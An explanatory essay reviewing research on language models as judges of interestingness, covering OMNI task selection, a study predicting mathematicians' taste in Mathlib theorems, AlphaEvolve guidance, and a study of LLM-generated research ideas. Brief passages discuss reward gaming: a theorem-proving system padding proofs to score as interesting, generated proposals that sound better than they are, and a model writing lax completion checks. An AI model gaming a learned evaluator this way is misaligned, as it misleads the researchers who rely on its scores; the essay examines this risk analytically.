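*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, and uses those predictions to decide what an agent should practise. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated world with far more tasks than it can usefully attempt. One established way to choose among them is learning progress, which favours tasks where the agent's success rate has recently changed. This avoids impossible tasks but can waste time on endless variations of an easy one.

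OMNI weights tasks by learning progress, then uses a language model to classify them as interesting or boring, given what the agent can already do. It multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001. The environment, not the language model, determines whether the agent has completed a task.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions. In Crafter they mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent always failed. The boring tasks were repeats, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. The table gives the median of ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

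| Way of choosing tasks | Crafter, all learnable tasks (of 105) | Crafter, interesting tasks (of 15) | BabyAI (of 1,364) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and the language model | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The guided agent even learned more of the boring tasks, presumably because making a stone pickaxe requires collecting plenty of wood first. The language model did almost as well as an oracle that the researchers built to identify interesting tasks correctly.

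These two tests are good evidence that a model of human taste can save effort as a guide. They are weaker evidence about whether such a guide resists exploitation, because the researchers wrote the tasks in advance and the agent gained nothing by making a task look interesting to the language model. The researchers also made the boring tasks obviously boring and did not test a guide with bad taste.

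In a third test, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed the tasks and also wrote the code that checks whether the agent has completed them. OMNI again learned more tasks than the other methods, but the check was no longer independent of the guide. For example, GPT-4's code for the task "Slice the potato with the knife" requires the agent to have the potato in view, then the knife, and then a sliced potato, but doesn't require it to pick up the knife.

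### How well a model can predict mathematicians' taste

AI systems now produce proofs faster than people can read them, so choosing which theorems are worth proving matters more. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tests models of taste against choices that mathematicians made, whereas OMNI's tests relied on its designers' idea of what is boring. It looks at which theorems contributors to Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, marked as a file's main results, put on lists of important theorems or gave a name.

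A simple statistical model used measurable features of each theorem, such as the length of its statement and the range of subfields its proof draws on. Given a main result and another theorem from the same subfield, it ranked the main result higher 78% of the time. A general language model given only the statements scored 76%, and the two combined scored 81%. When the language model was also given the proofs, it matched the statistical model. It did better only on the curated lists, which Gangloff attributes to its having learned which results people already teach and survey. That advantage presumably helps least with new kinds of mathematics, where there are no such results yet.

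Mathematicians also shared most of their taste. One common set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal for each of the three ways of singling out a theorem. A single guide could therefore serve most of the community, although mathematicians may agree partly because they learned habits from each other.

An accuracy of 78% on pairs is useful for ordering a search but poor for pruning one. If the scores of theorems that mathematicians single out and those of ordinary theorems follow normal distributions with equal spreads, a system that kept only theorems scoring higher than 90% of ordinary ones would discard about 57% of the singled-out theorems. With the combined predictor, it would still discard about half.

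Gangloff ranked existing theorems, which nobody had written to score well. The shared weights favour proofs that are long relative to their statements. A system rewarded for interesting theorems could therefore pad its proofs with unnecessary steps, and Lean would accept them because it checks only whether a theorem is true. If a model of taste decides which true theorems count as discoveries, it is the final selector.

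### What a guide leaves untried

In OMNI, a misjudgement by the language model could leave a good task almost untried. Suppose the model wrongly labels one task boring and labels 15 others with the same learning progress interesting. The agent then practises the misjudged task about once in 15,000 attempts. With so little practice, its success rate on the task will hardly change, so learning progress won't make the task more likely to be chosen either, and little evidence of the model's mistake will accumulate.

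One AlphaEvolve experiment shows that advice can help a search but also limit it. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a long sequence of plus and minus ones that stays balanced in a certain sense. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. Without advice, AlphaEvolve reached about 200 before its progress slowed. When the researchers suggested multiplicative sequences, in which the first few terms determine many later ones, or something close to them, it reached 380 in the same time. But mathematicians already knew that no exactly multiplicative sequence of this kind has more than 344 terms, so the advice pointed away from the longest sequence, and a system that used only exactly multiplicative sequences could not have reached 380.

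Guiding a search with a mix of models may help. The team found that runs using only the most capable language models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones too. The team suspects that the weaker models suggested different approaches, even though their ideas were generally worse.

A model that guides the choice of research ideas is probably biased towards caution. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers focus too much on technical validity and give novelty less weight than experts do. A guide with that bias would keep recommending sound but familiar projects. Experiments would show which of those projects worked, but would not reveal the more novel projects that the laboratory had missed.

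### Research ideas judged before anyone tests them

Carrying out an experiment provides a separate check on the idea behind it, but this is slow and expensive. Most systems that generate research ideas therefore rely on language models to judge them. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about how to prompt language models, and randomly assigned one idea to each. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote short papers on the results.

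A model judge helped select which generated ideas were tested. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system produced 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which repeatedly compares pairs of ideas with similar records. However, the scores below all come from human experts, who rated the ideas from 1 to 10 before and after execution without knowing who or what had written them.

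| Measure | Experts' ideas, before → after | Generated ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The generated ideas were rated higher than the experts' ideas before execution, but their ratings fell significantly more on every measure afterwards. They finished below the experts' ideas, though that final difference isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. Ratings before execution only weakly predicted ratings afterwards. Among the generated ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards, so choosing among them by excitement would probably have worked worse than choosing at random.

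Some of the drop came from changes to the plans. Six generated ideas called for human evaluators, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic evaluation to save time and money. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions. Reviewers of the finished papers also considered things that the first reviewers had mostly ignored or had to guess at, such as missing comparisons, cost, and whether the method worked.

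The pipeline selected ideas for their appeal, and the appeal didn't last, but the study can't establish that the pipeline exploited the model judge. Si and colleagues didn't compare highly ranked generated ideas with unranked ones, so the generator may write proposals that sound better than they are even without a ranking step. The study does show that human experts also overrated the ideas, so replacing the model judge with people would not have provided a reliable check, at least for short proposals of this kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model by now, and the size of the gap may have changed.

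A better test would record a model judge's score for every idea, carry out a random sample regardless of score, and compare the scores with the results. 2026 systems that report both for the same ideas are hard to find. One obvious reason is time, since carrying out 4,000 ideas at 103 hours each would take about 200 working years. Researchers therefore need some kind of ranking to choose which ideas to test.

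Si and colleagues suggest training models on the outcomes of past experiments to predict whether an idea will work. Such a model could rank and filter ideas, or its predictions could be the reward for training a system that generates them. In the second use, the prediction would be the objective, with no experiment to correct it during training. They also propose using experimental results directly, either to improve the next round of ideas or as the training reward, so that the final test of an idea would still be an experiment.
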